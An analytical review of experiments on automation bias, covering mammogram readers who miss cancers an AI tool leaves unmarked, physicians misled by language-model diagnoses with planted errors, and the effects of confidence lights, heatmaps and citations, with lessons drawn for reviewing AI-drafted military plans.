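Much of the gap between 34% and 7% comes from the studies' different denominators. The 34% from Pesapane and colleagues is a share of only the readings in which they had made the AI wrong. The 7% from Rosbach and colleagues is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right and automation bias was impossible.

If the mammogram readers saw the AI second in half of all their readings, as they did in half of those with shifted categories, they did so in 600 readings. The 61 answers they abandoned would then be about 10% of those readings, not far from the pathologists' 7%.

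The pathology result can also be converted to a share of the readings in which the AI was wrong. All 28 pathology experts saw the same 20 AI estimates, so each estimate on the wrong side of the line accounts for 28 readings. If the AI was on the wrong side for four patches, the experts gave up correct answers in 38 of 112 readings, or 34%, the same rate as the mammogram readers. If it was wrong for ten, the rate is 14%. It is unlikely to have been wrong for more than ten, because many of its estimates were very accurate. The pathologists may therefore have been no more resistant to wrong advice than the radiologists.

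If the difference is real, the type of error could explain it. A one-step shift on the BI-RADS scale is hard to refute from the image, but the pathologists' screen marked the cells the AI had detected, so an expert could see if the AI had counted the wrong ones. More than half of the pathologists also had over 15 years of experience. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience brackets, or by 0.18 from lowest to highest.

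Confidence was a less reliable guide. Experts who were confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were confident when they could see the AI's estimate relied on it more. Perhaps agreeing with the AI made them confident. Whatever the reason, a supervisor shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted answer as a sign that the reviewer has checked it.

### Time pressure

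The pathology experts estimated half of the patches in each round under a ten-second countdown. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 readings with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those readings, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 readings and the errors varied widely.

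The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI is firmer. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and average reliance on the 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. This may have been a reasonable response, since the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 15.3 without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Relying on the AI may have limited the added error, although the experiment was too small to establish that the AI helped more under time pressure than without it.

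Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. They also note that pressure in a pathology department comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. Military planning is more like the pathology department, because a staff with six hours to produce an order can choose which parts of a draft to check and may skip some entirely. An experiment with a countdown on each item doesn't test this.

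### Whether a first view protects

Pesapane advises residents to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. His own experiment gives little evidence that it protects them. The pathology study can't settle the question, because every expert worked in the same order. The two rounds were also two weeks apart, and few people would remember a percentage they had given for one of 20 patches, so in the second round the experts were effectively looking at each image for the first time with the AI's estimate beside it.

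A clinician who judges first and keeps that judgment after seeing the AI's advice may still rely on the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents sometimes changed their confidence in a rating but not the rating itself, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The researchers suggest that such a change may reflect passive reassurance, whereas a resident who changes a rating because the AI highlighted a finding may have looked at the image again.

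In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that the two agreed more often when the first reader was the more experienced one. It also cites a study in which second readers who could see the first reader's opinion were more likely than those who could not to recall a patient the first reader had recalled.

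When a screening reader can't see a colleague's opinion, the reader's answer stands and others resolve any disagreement. Pesapane's radiologists could change their own first answers, and in about a third of the readings with a wrong AI category, they replaced a correct one. If being able to change the answer explains the difference, asking an officer to sketch a course of action before opening the model's draft won't help much as long as the same officer can quietly abandon the sketch. It would be safer for a second officer to see both versions and ask why the first one changed. None of these studies tested such a rule.

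## Cancers that the AI failed to mark

A screening tool can fail to mark a tumour. The clinician reading the image then has no AI suggestion to question, unlike the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who could see the wrong category that the AI suggested.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of error in ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial tool made by Lunit, which scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marks any that score 10 or more. The tool's errors were real, but the researchers chose mammograms on which it made many. It missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it, and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14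 of the 20 healthy women.

On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the healthy women it wrongly marked, their median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. With 14 mammograms in each group, these percentages translate easily into the number of women whom the median reader would have recalled for further tests:

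| Mammograms | Recalls without AI | Recalls with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the tool missed | 10 | 5.5 |
| 14 healthy women whom the tool wrongly marked | 11 | 8.5 |

The halves arise because the median of ten readers lies midway between the fifth and the sixth.

Every reader seems to have caught fewer of these cancers with AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity, from a test that compares each reader's scores with and without AI. With ten readers, this is the smallest value the exact version of that test can produce, and it occurs only when all ten scores move in the same direction. If the researchers ran the test some other way, the p value wouldn't show that every reader did worse.

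### How a missing mark can reduce search

A clinician reading a mammogram has to decide when to stop looking, and a good AI tool gives them a reason to stop sooner when it marks nothing. Suppose that 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that a tool marks nine of them along with a tenth of the healthy women. Only one of the remaining 892 women has cancer. Searching their mammograms less thoroughly is reasonable, but it makes the clinician more likely to miss that one cancer.

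RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports a similar explanation from the researcher Jesse Gommers, who thinks low AI scores reassure readers and marks act as visual cues. In his team's experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the tumours, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). They were also more accurate overall, so a narrower search isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when the tumour lies somewhere the tool gave no reason to look. Rezazade Mehrizi, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, considers it most dangerous when the human and the AI "look at the same thing, and drift together."

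*Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) distinguishes search errors, in which the radiologist never looks at the tumour, from decision errors, in which the radiologist sees it but doesn't recognise it as malignant. The researchers used a threshold of two seconds of gaze to separate them. When they lowered the radiation dose of the scans, radiologists missed more of the metastases prone to search errors, but the dose made no clear difference to how often they missed those prone to decision errors.

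When the AI marks nothing on a mammogram, a reader might skip part of the breast, or might look straight at a faint shadow and dismiss it because the tool had not marked it. Telling readers to search more carefully would help only with the first error.

### How little the readers' gaze changed

For the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) a second with AI and 0.47 without it. The median reading took 25 seconds when the screen showed no marks, so the difference is less than one fixation per mammogram. But the median reader missed eight or nine of the 14 cancers with AI, compared with four without it.

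A reader who makes one fewer fixation could miss a cancer if that fixation would have fallen on the tumour. But an average over the whole mammogram doesn't show which areas the readers stopped looking at, so it can't separate search errors from decision errors. To separate them, the researchers would have to compare how long each reader looked at each missed tumour in the two rounds.

The published accounts differ on a second measure, the length of each fixation, which fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this change for the missed cancers. The conference abstract and the full paper, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, report it for the healthy women whom the tool wrongly marked. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers, who take the shorter fixations as a sign of "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. Pesapane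 is therefore wrong to write that readers spent less time on the mammograms that contained cancer.

He also overstates the evidence when he writes that the eye-tracking data explained the mechanism. For the missed cancers, the evidence is a 6% fall in the fixation rate, with a p value of 0.03. The rate itself is puzzling, because one half-second fixation every two seconds would fill only about a quarter of the reading time. The researchers presumably counted only some of the pauses in gaze. Eye trackers also lose data. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with three radiologists, excluded readings in which the tracker had captured too little of the gaze. It excluded more from two of the radiologists than from the third, particularly in the second session. Such uneven losses could produce a difference of a few per cent between rounds. The fall in cancers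 found is much better established than the change in gaze that might explain it.

### Why false alarms did not mislead these readers

A false mark gives the reader a specific spot to check. An experienced reader can recognise the tissue there as harmless and move on, much as the neuroradiologists did with harmless vessels in the aneurysm study. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the tool placed three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on it when working alone, but only two did with AI.

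This explains why false marks might do no harm, but not why readers did better with them than with no AI. Perhaps the scores reassured them. The three marks on that mammogram scored only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and a reader already worried about the area could reasonably take a 35 to mean it was probably harmless. The researchers count such a mammogram as a false alarm because the tool displayed a mark, even though the mark's low score may have given readers a reason not to recall the patient.

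False marks could also do little harm, because the median reader working alone had already recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women, so the marks could have added at most three. Wrong flags could mislead Bernstein's radiologists more often, and led them to send many more healthy patients for CT. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 70% to 76% of its false alarms (a range because the published shares for false alarms add up to more than 100%). Some of those readers would have made the same mistakes alone, but these figures don't suggest that false alarms are easier to resist than misses.

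Hall concludes that readers' scepticism towards false marks is "reasonably well-calibrated". That is generous, because the median reader using AI still recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women.

Taib's team recommends that manufacturers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. The simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the score at which a mark appears, but that also puts more marks on the screen. The researchers warn against adding marks because readers took a median of 34 seconds when there were four or more, compared with 25 seconds when there were none. Mammograms with many marks probably look more complicated anyway, so the marks may not have caused all of the delay. The greater risk is that readers elsewhere will not dismiss false marks as easily as these ten did.

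### What the design can support

Recalls fell in both rows of the table. If the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women even if the AI had no influence on them. The comparison can't rule this out, because all ten readers used the AI in the second round. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also had radiologists read without AI first and with it six weeks later.

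A second group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown how far recall rates drift on their own. The 26 cancers that the tool marked offer a partial check, because a general reluctance to recall would tend to lower sensitivity on those too. Still, the tool probably caused most of the fall in detections. Readers this experienced would be unlikely to lose nearly half of their detections in six weeks without an outside cause, and any memory of the images should have helped them the second time.

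The size of the effect in a real clinic is harder to estimate because two-thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of mammograms from five NHS services, screening found about 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the first reader correctly cleared about 95% of women without cancer. Taib's readers cleared a far smaller share of the 14 women whom the AI wrongly marked, probably because those mammograms also looked suspicious to people, and perhaps because the readers came to expect cancer.

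In this test set, the tool's overall verdict also did not help identify who had cancer. Of the 40 women it flagged, 65% had the disease, and of the 20 it did not flag, 70% did. Readers who relax when a tool finds nothing would do badly on such a set, although the same habit might hurt their performance very little in a clinic.

Other differences could make ordinary screening more dangerous than the test. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, points out that readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rarer. The ten readers also had little experience with AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who have grown used to an accurate system might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update. The experiment is good evidence that readers are more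 likely to miss a cancer when the AI fails to mark it, but the figure of 32 percentage points applies only to these readers and 14 cancers.

AI may still increase the total number of cancers that radiologists find. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a prospective study in which general radiologists using AI detected cancer at a rate close to that of breast specialists. Pesapane contrasts this with Taib's result and argues that the human reader accounts for the difference. A simpler explanation is that the headline result from Taib's team concerns only cancers that the AI missed, whereas a detection rate also includes cancers that the AI found. AI can therefore make radiologists worse at finding the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers overall.

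### Omissions in other tasks

Two earlier experiments that tested people with and without the software found losses of a similar size. The medical students in the prescribing experiment missed the dangerous drug 29 percentage points more often when the software failed to flag it than when they worked unaided. Bernstein's radiologists had a miss rate 18 to 30 points higher when the sham AI had called a cancer normal. The losses are probably similar by coincidence, because the tasks and the people were so different, but in all three experiments people using the software overlooked things they would have caught alone.

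Breast screening with two readers provides a less direct test. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. As first reader, the AI caught 83.6% of cancers and the radiologists caught an average of 84.3%. The second reading raised sensitivity by less than two points, to 85.2%, when the AI had read first, and by about six points, to 90.7%, when a radiologist had.

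Second readers may have searched less after the AI cleared a mammogram, but there are other explanations. The AI may have missed cancers that are also hard for people to detect. It also raised more false alarms than the radiologists. It cleared only 71.5% of healthy women, while the radiologists cleared 84.5%, so second readers may have learned to dismiss its alarms, including some correct ones. They would then be relying on the AI too little, which would lower the same total.

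A reviewer of any draft has a similar problem. The reviewer can check each paragraph, as a screening reader can check each mark, but nothing in a plan shows that an enemy option is missing. The drafter may have rightly ruled the option out, or may never have thought of it. To find out, the reviewer has to search beyond the draft, and people may do less of that when they have a finished draft than when they start from a blank page.

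## Language-model diagnoses with planted errors

A language model writes out its diagnosis, listing the most likely diseases, the findings for and against each, and the tests to order next. This resembles a drafted course of action more than a mark on a mammogram does, because the reader has to follow an argument and may find most of it sound. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure how far physicians accept such advice when it is partly wrong.

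The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional sources, or neither. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations that contained planted errors for three of the six vignettes.

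The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. In an invented example, a patient has chest pain, breathlessness and a swollen calf after a long flight, which suggests a blood clot in the lung. The altered recommendation puts pneumonia first, cites a mild fever in support and leaves out the swollen calf. A physician can catch the error by rereading the vignette, but nothing in the recommendation itself looks wrong.

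Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the answers. The preprint gives these results:

| Measure | No planted errors | Errors in three of six vignettes | Gap in points | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

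The interval for the reasoning score may be too narrow. Each physician supplied six of the 264 answers, so the answers are not independent, yet the interval is slightly narrower than a simple calculation would give if they were. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because adjusting for the difficulty of the vignettes can narrow an interval. An interval twice as wide would still exclude zero.

### How much the wrong advice cost

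The averages in the table understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the group with planted errors were sound. If physicians in both groups did equally well on those three vignettes, the whole gap came from the other three. It would be twice as large there, about 23 points on the reasoning score and 29 points on the top diagnosis.

Some physicians also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarised the trial for practising doctors, reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so wrong advice can't have misled the other 30%. If the 29-point loss fell entirely on those who consulted the model, their loss was about 41 points, which is within the range of 37 to 60 points that Dratsch and colleagues found among mammogram readers. The tasks are very different, and the calculation assumes that everyone who consulted the model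 did so for the flawed vignettes. Still, it suggests that the freedom to ignore the model protected physicians mainly because some of them never opened its advice.

Physicians also lost points on parts of the answer other than the final diagnosis. Under the scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they named three possible diagnoses, gave findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The choice of the most likely diagnosis was worth only two points. If the scorers gave one point for each diagnosis's supporting findings and one for its opposing findings, the maximum was 23 points, so a wrong choice lost at most 9% of the score. Getting the top diagnosis wrong in 14 more cases out of 100 would then explain only about one percentage point of the 11.6-point gap. Most of the rest must have come from worse lists of possible diagnoses,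 misjudged findings and poorer next steps.

If officers respond to drafts in the same way, an error in a draft could worsen the staff's estimate of the enemy and its list of tasks as well as its choice of course of action. A test that records only whether that choice was wrong would miss much of the damage.

A low score doesn't prove that a physician adopted the planted error. The plan awards points for correct answers, so a physician who rejected the model's wrong diagnosis and chose a different wrong one would lose the same points for that choice. Most of the additional errors probably came from following the advice, since physicians with unaltered advice chose the right diagnosis nine times out of ten. Confirming this would require counting how many wrong answers matched the planted ones.

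### No group without advice

Both groups received advice from ChatGPT, so this trial has no unaided group, like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

An earlier trial in Pakistan, run between December 2024 and May 2025, offers a rough substitute for the missing group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also gave AI-trained physicians 75 minutes for up to six vignettes and scored similar parts of their answers. Among the 58 physicians who finished, those who could use a language model averaged 71.4% per case, while those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%.

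In the planted-error trial, the physicians' implied score on the three flawed vignettes was about 62%. If they would have scored 43% alone, even the flawed advice helped them. That is possible because a recommendation with one serious error can still contain useful findings and sensible tests. But the vignettes may have been easier than those in the earlier trial, since physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in this trial and the model's users scored 71.4% in the earlier one.

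The trial therefore supports the claim that physicians who consult a language model lose much of its potential benefit when its advice contains errors. It does not establish whether they diagnose less accurately than they would have without the model, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to provide it.

### What these trials say about AI training

Everyone in the planted-error trial had taken the 20-hour course, including the part on evaluating a model's output. The result shows that such a course doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. Untrained physicians might have done worse, so the course wasn't necessarily useless.

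The earlier trial has the same limitation. According to its abstract, the result underlines a "critical need for AI education". But the physicians with and without the language model had all received the training, so the 27.5-point adjusted difference between the two groups measures the benefit of having the model. The trained physicians who used the model scored 11.5 points below the model working alone, so training did not enable them to use everything the model got right.

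In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial of GPT-4 by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), access to the model raised scores by only two points, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Training might explain part of the difference between this result and the one in Pakistan, but the physicians in Pakistan also had far more room to improve, because they scored 43% without the model, compared with 74% in the GPT-4 trial.

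Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compared instructed and uninstructed radiologists and found no significant difference, but their videos were a much weaker intervention than a 20-hour course with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) pilots an intermediate intervention for second-year medical students, who attend a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then do an exercise with a chatbot. It describes empirical evaluation of automation bias at that stage of training as limited.

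A proper test would randomise people to training or no training, record their initial answers, and then show both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. A course that only made people suspicious would raise their relative self-reliance and lower their relative AI reliance, but they could still get no more answers right than before. Until someone runs such a test with officers, an army has little basis for treating a completed AI course as evidence that a reviewer will catch a model's errors.

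### A warning light from three models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help physicians while they were reading the advice. The abstract of their preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six vignettes. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's six recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

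The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the researchers planned to set the light. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate how confident they are in the recommendation, and the computer takes the average of the three. The colour depends on how that average compares with ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy:

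- Red: the average is below the benchmark accuracy.
- Orange: the average is at or above the benchmark accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: all three models are 100% confident.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90% and the three models give ratings of 98%, 98% and 80%. The average is 92%, so the light is orange even though one rating is much lower. With the other two at 98%, the third would have to fall below 74% to turn the light red. Averaging keeps one erratic model from setting off false alarms, but it can also mask a correct warning when only one model detects the error.

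The rule also compares two different kinds of number. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that ChatGPT answered correctly, whereas a confidence rating is a model's own estimate for one case. With a benchmark of 90%, the light will almost never turn red if the models' ratings are consistently 95% or more, and it will always be red if they are consistently 85%. Averaging the ratings of three models is meant to reduce the effect of any one model's poor calibration, but it doesn't help if all three are overconfident.

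### Whether the light helped on the wrong cases

Physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The interval includes both a very small benefit and a large one. The trial had 72 participants, although the registered plan was for 50. This is harmless if the researchers decided to recruit more people without looking at the results, but a small p value is easier to obtain if they extended the trial after an unconvincing early look.

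The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six vignettes, so it doesn't establish that the signal helped with the wrong recommendations in particular. The gains on the wrong and the right recommendations must add up to about 15 points. Physicians might have gained 15 points on the wrong ones and nothing on the right ones, as the researchers hoped. They might have gained 20 on the wrong ones and lost 5 on the right ones because the warnings made them doubt good advice. Or they might have gained about the same on both, perhaps because the rating made them read every recommendation more carefully.

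Whether to use the signal depends on which of these possibilities is true. If the signal lowers scores by five points when the model is right and raises them by 20 when the model is wrong, it improves the average score only if the model is wrong more than one time in five. The registration's aims include comparing vignettes with different light colours. Qazi and colleagues also promise to release anonymised data when the article is published, which would let others separate the wrong recommendations from the right ones.

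The effect of the light is also uncertain, because the physicians who saw it also saw the benchmark accuracy. That could have made them more careful by reminding them that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong. Separating the two effects would take one group that saw only the benchmark accuracy and another that saw only the light.

The results of the two planted-error trials also can't show how much of the damage the signal repaired, because the planned scoring changed completely between them. The 7.6-point gain here therefore can't be read as recovering about two-thirds of the 11.6 points lost in the 2025 trial. The registration reproduced by Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks clinical trials, gives 18 points for the best top diagnosis. On the same assumption about findings as before, the maximum is 30, so the top diagnosis makes up 60% of the score, compared with about 9% in the earlier plan. Choosing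 the right diagnosis in 13 more cases out of 100 would be enough to produce the whole 7.6-point gain, with no other improvement in the answers.

### When the models share an error

The light can warn a physician about a wrong recommendation only if at least one model rates it doubtful enough. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But suppose every model misses the same 15% of errors, and the models miss the remaining errors independently. Each still misses 20% overall, but all three now miss the same error about 15% of the time. Adding a fourth or fifth model would barely help, because it would miss that same 15% too.

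Different language models can make the same errors because they learn from much of the same text. They can share an outdated medical rule, for example, or favour the same common disease over a rare one. They also read the same vignette, so if it omits the patient's swollen calf, none of them can use that sign to question a diagnosis of pneumonia.

In this trial the overlap was greater still, because GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters. That probably did little harm, because the researchers planted the errors and GPT-5.1 may never have made them itself. It is more likely to miss its own mistakes. The same doubt applies to the heatmaps in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. A better test would be to collect wrong recommendations that the model produced on its own and count how often the light turned red.

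On a shared error, the signal could be worse than no signal, because a physician who doubts a recommendation might drop those doubts after seeing a green light, or an orange one with a rating of 97%. The light also comes with no explanation for the physician to check, whereas a citation at least names a source. The planned display shows a standard safety warning even when the light is green, but because the warning appears every time, physicians can't use it to identify which recommendation is wrong.

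False alarms would matter more in a clinic than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. In the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, 80% of the red lights would flag wrong recommendations. That share would fall to 31% with a model that is wrong one time in ten. Physicians who found that most red lights were false alarms might reasonably start to ignore them.

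A headquarters could use other models to check a drafted course of action in the same way, but one colour for a whole plan would be less useful than one colour for a diagnosis, because a plan contains many separate claims and nearly all of them might be correct. The models could instead rate each claim, such as that a bridge can carry the unit's vehicles or that the fuel will last. But if every model relied on the same intelligence summary, and it gave the wrong load limit for the bridge, they could all rate the crossing as safe, so an engineer's report from the bridge would be a better check than a fourth model.

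## Explanations and citations attached to wrong advice

An explanation or a citation gives physicians something to check, which might help them notice when an AI is wrong. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make their models' logic transparent for this reason. An experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used heatmaps to test whether explanations help in this way, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site.

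The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each reviewed nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They did two alone, then six with an AI's ratings, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. In three of the six vignettes with AI ratings, the ratings came from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap of the chest X-ray with each rating, and 231 to see the rating alone.

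One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is common at that age but has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with each kind of advice:

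| Model | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven points. Heatmaps recovered about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the standard model, heatmaps raised accuracy by 1.5 points. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to recognise a biased model, the gain should have been much larger with the biased models than with the standard one.

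The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have, an error of commission. The drop on a single diagnosis may be larger than the table shows, because each score averages three judgments per patient. If the bias affected only one of the three, as in the pneumonia example, and clinicians judged the other two as well as they did without the AI, their accuracy on that one fell by about 34 points. The unaided vignettes always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of any change from the baseline, but not the small difference between the two randomly assigned groups.

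Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Someone who doesn't expect that fault may not know what to conclude from a highlighted rib. Radiologists might have done better, since they specialise in reading images and these participants don't, but even specialists may gain little from heatmaps. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Heatmaps seemed to help more in the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, though the planted errors there may have exaggerated the benefit.

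### Explanations in words

A written explanation should be easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or with step-by-step reasoning.

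Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. But when the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time if they had seen its reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time if they had seen almost no reasoning. These figures give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

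Part of the advantage came from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this. Perhaps the reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which would raise their accuracy without making them better at catching mistakes.

Radiologists did worst on wrong advice when the model gave a ranked list. They chose its wrong first option as their diagnosis in 63% of cases where its explanation was sound and 80% where the explanation was also wrong. Each format's percentages come from different patients, because the model was wrong about seven cases with the list, five with the bare diagnosis and four with the reasoning. The seven list cases may simply have been more misleading. The result is still a warning for planners, because a model that drafts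 and ranks several courses of action produces something much like this list.

### Citations and false reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied advice that came with sources. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated each passage, and kept or changed their answer.

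Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across the 736 answers, physicians corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3%, and their relative self-reliance was 64.6%. Those averages conceal a large difference between answers that seemed to have support and answers that did not:

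| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer after being wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer about two-thirds of the time when at least one citation looked convincing, but almost never when the citations looked weak.

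Every answer had citations. An answer went into the left-hand column if the physician judged that at least one passage supported it, not by random assignment. The physicians made that judgment after seeing CORA's answer, so two of them could place the same answer in different columns.

The direction of cause is therefore uncertain. A convincing passage may have changed a physician's mind, but a physician who already leaned towards CORA's answer might have read the passage generously. One who knew the subject well would have been more likely both to notice a weak citation and to keep the right answer. The instructions told physicians to rate the support separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this above every rating. That may have reduced the problem, but it can't have made the two groups of answers comparable. Chanda and colleagues call their estimates of harm imprecise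 and observational.

### When a convincing citation helps on balance

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that convincing citations did cause the whole difference. With a again as the share of cases in which only the AI is right, and b the share in which only the physician is, the net effect of the advice is

with a convincing citation: 0.77a − 0.65b

without one: 0.34a − 0.08b.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the effect of the citation, 0.43a − 0.57b. The effect is positive only if a is more than about 1.3 times b. In the experiment, a was 171 cases and b was 48, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, so convincing citations would have produced about 46 more right answers out of 736, a gain of about six percentage points.

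The condition can be met only if the AI is more accurate than the expert. The cases that both get right cancel out, so a minus b is the AI's accuracy minus the physician's. CORA was right 87.5% of the time and the unaided physicians 70.8%, which left plenty of room for citations to help. If an expert and an AI are equally accurate, a equals b and a convincing citation does more harm than good. If only the AI is right in 10 of every 100 cases and only the expert in another 10, the citation would correct 4.3 more answers and spoil 5.7 more. Experts might resist bad citations better than these rates assume, but nobody has measured that.

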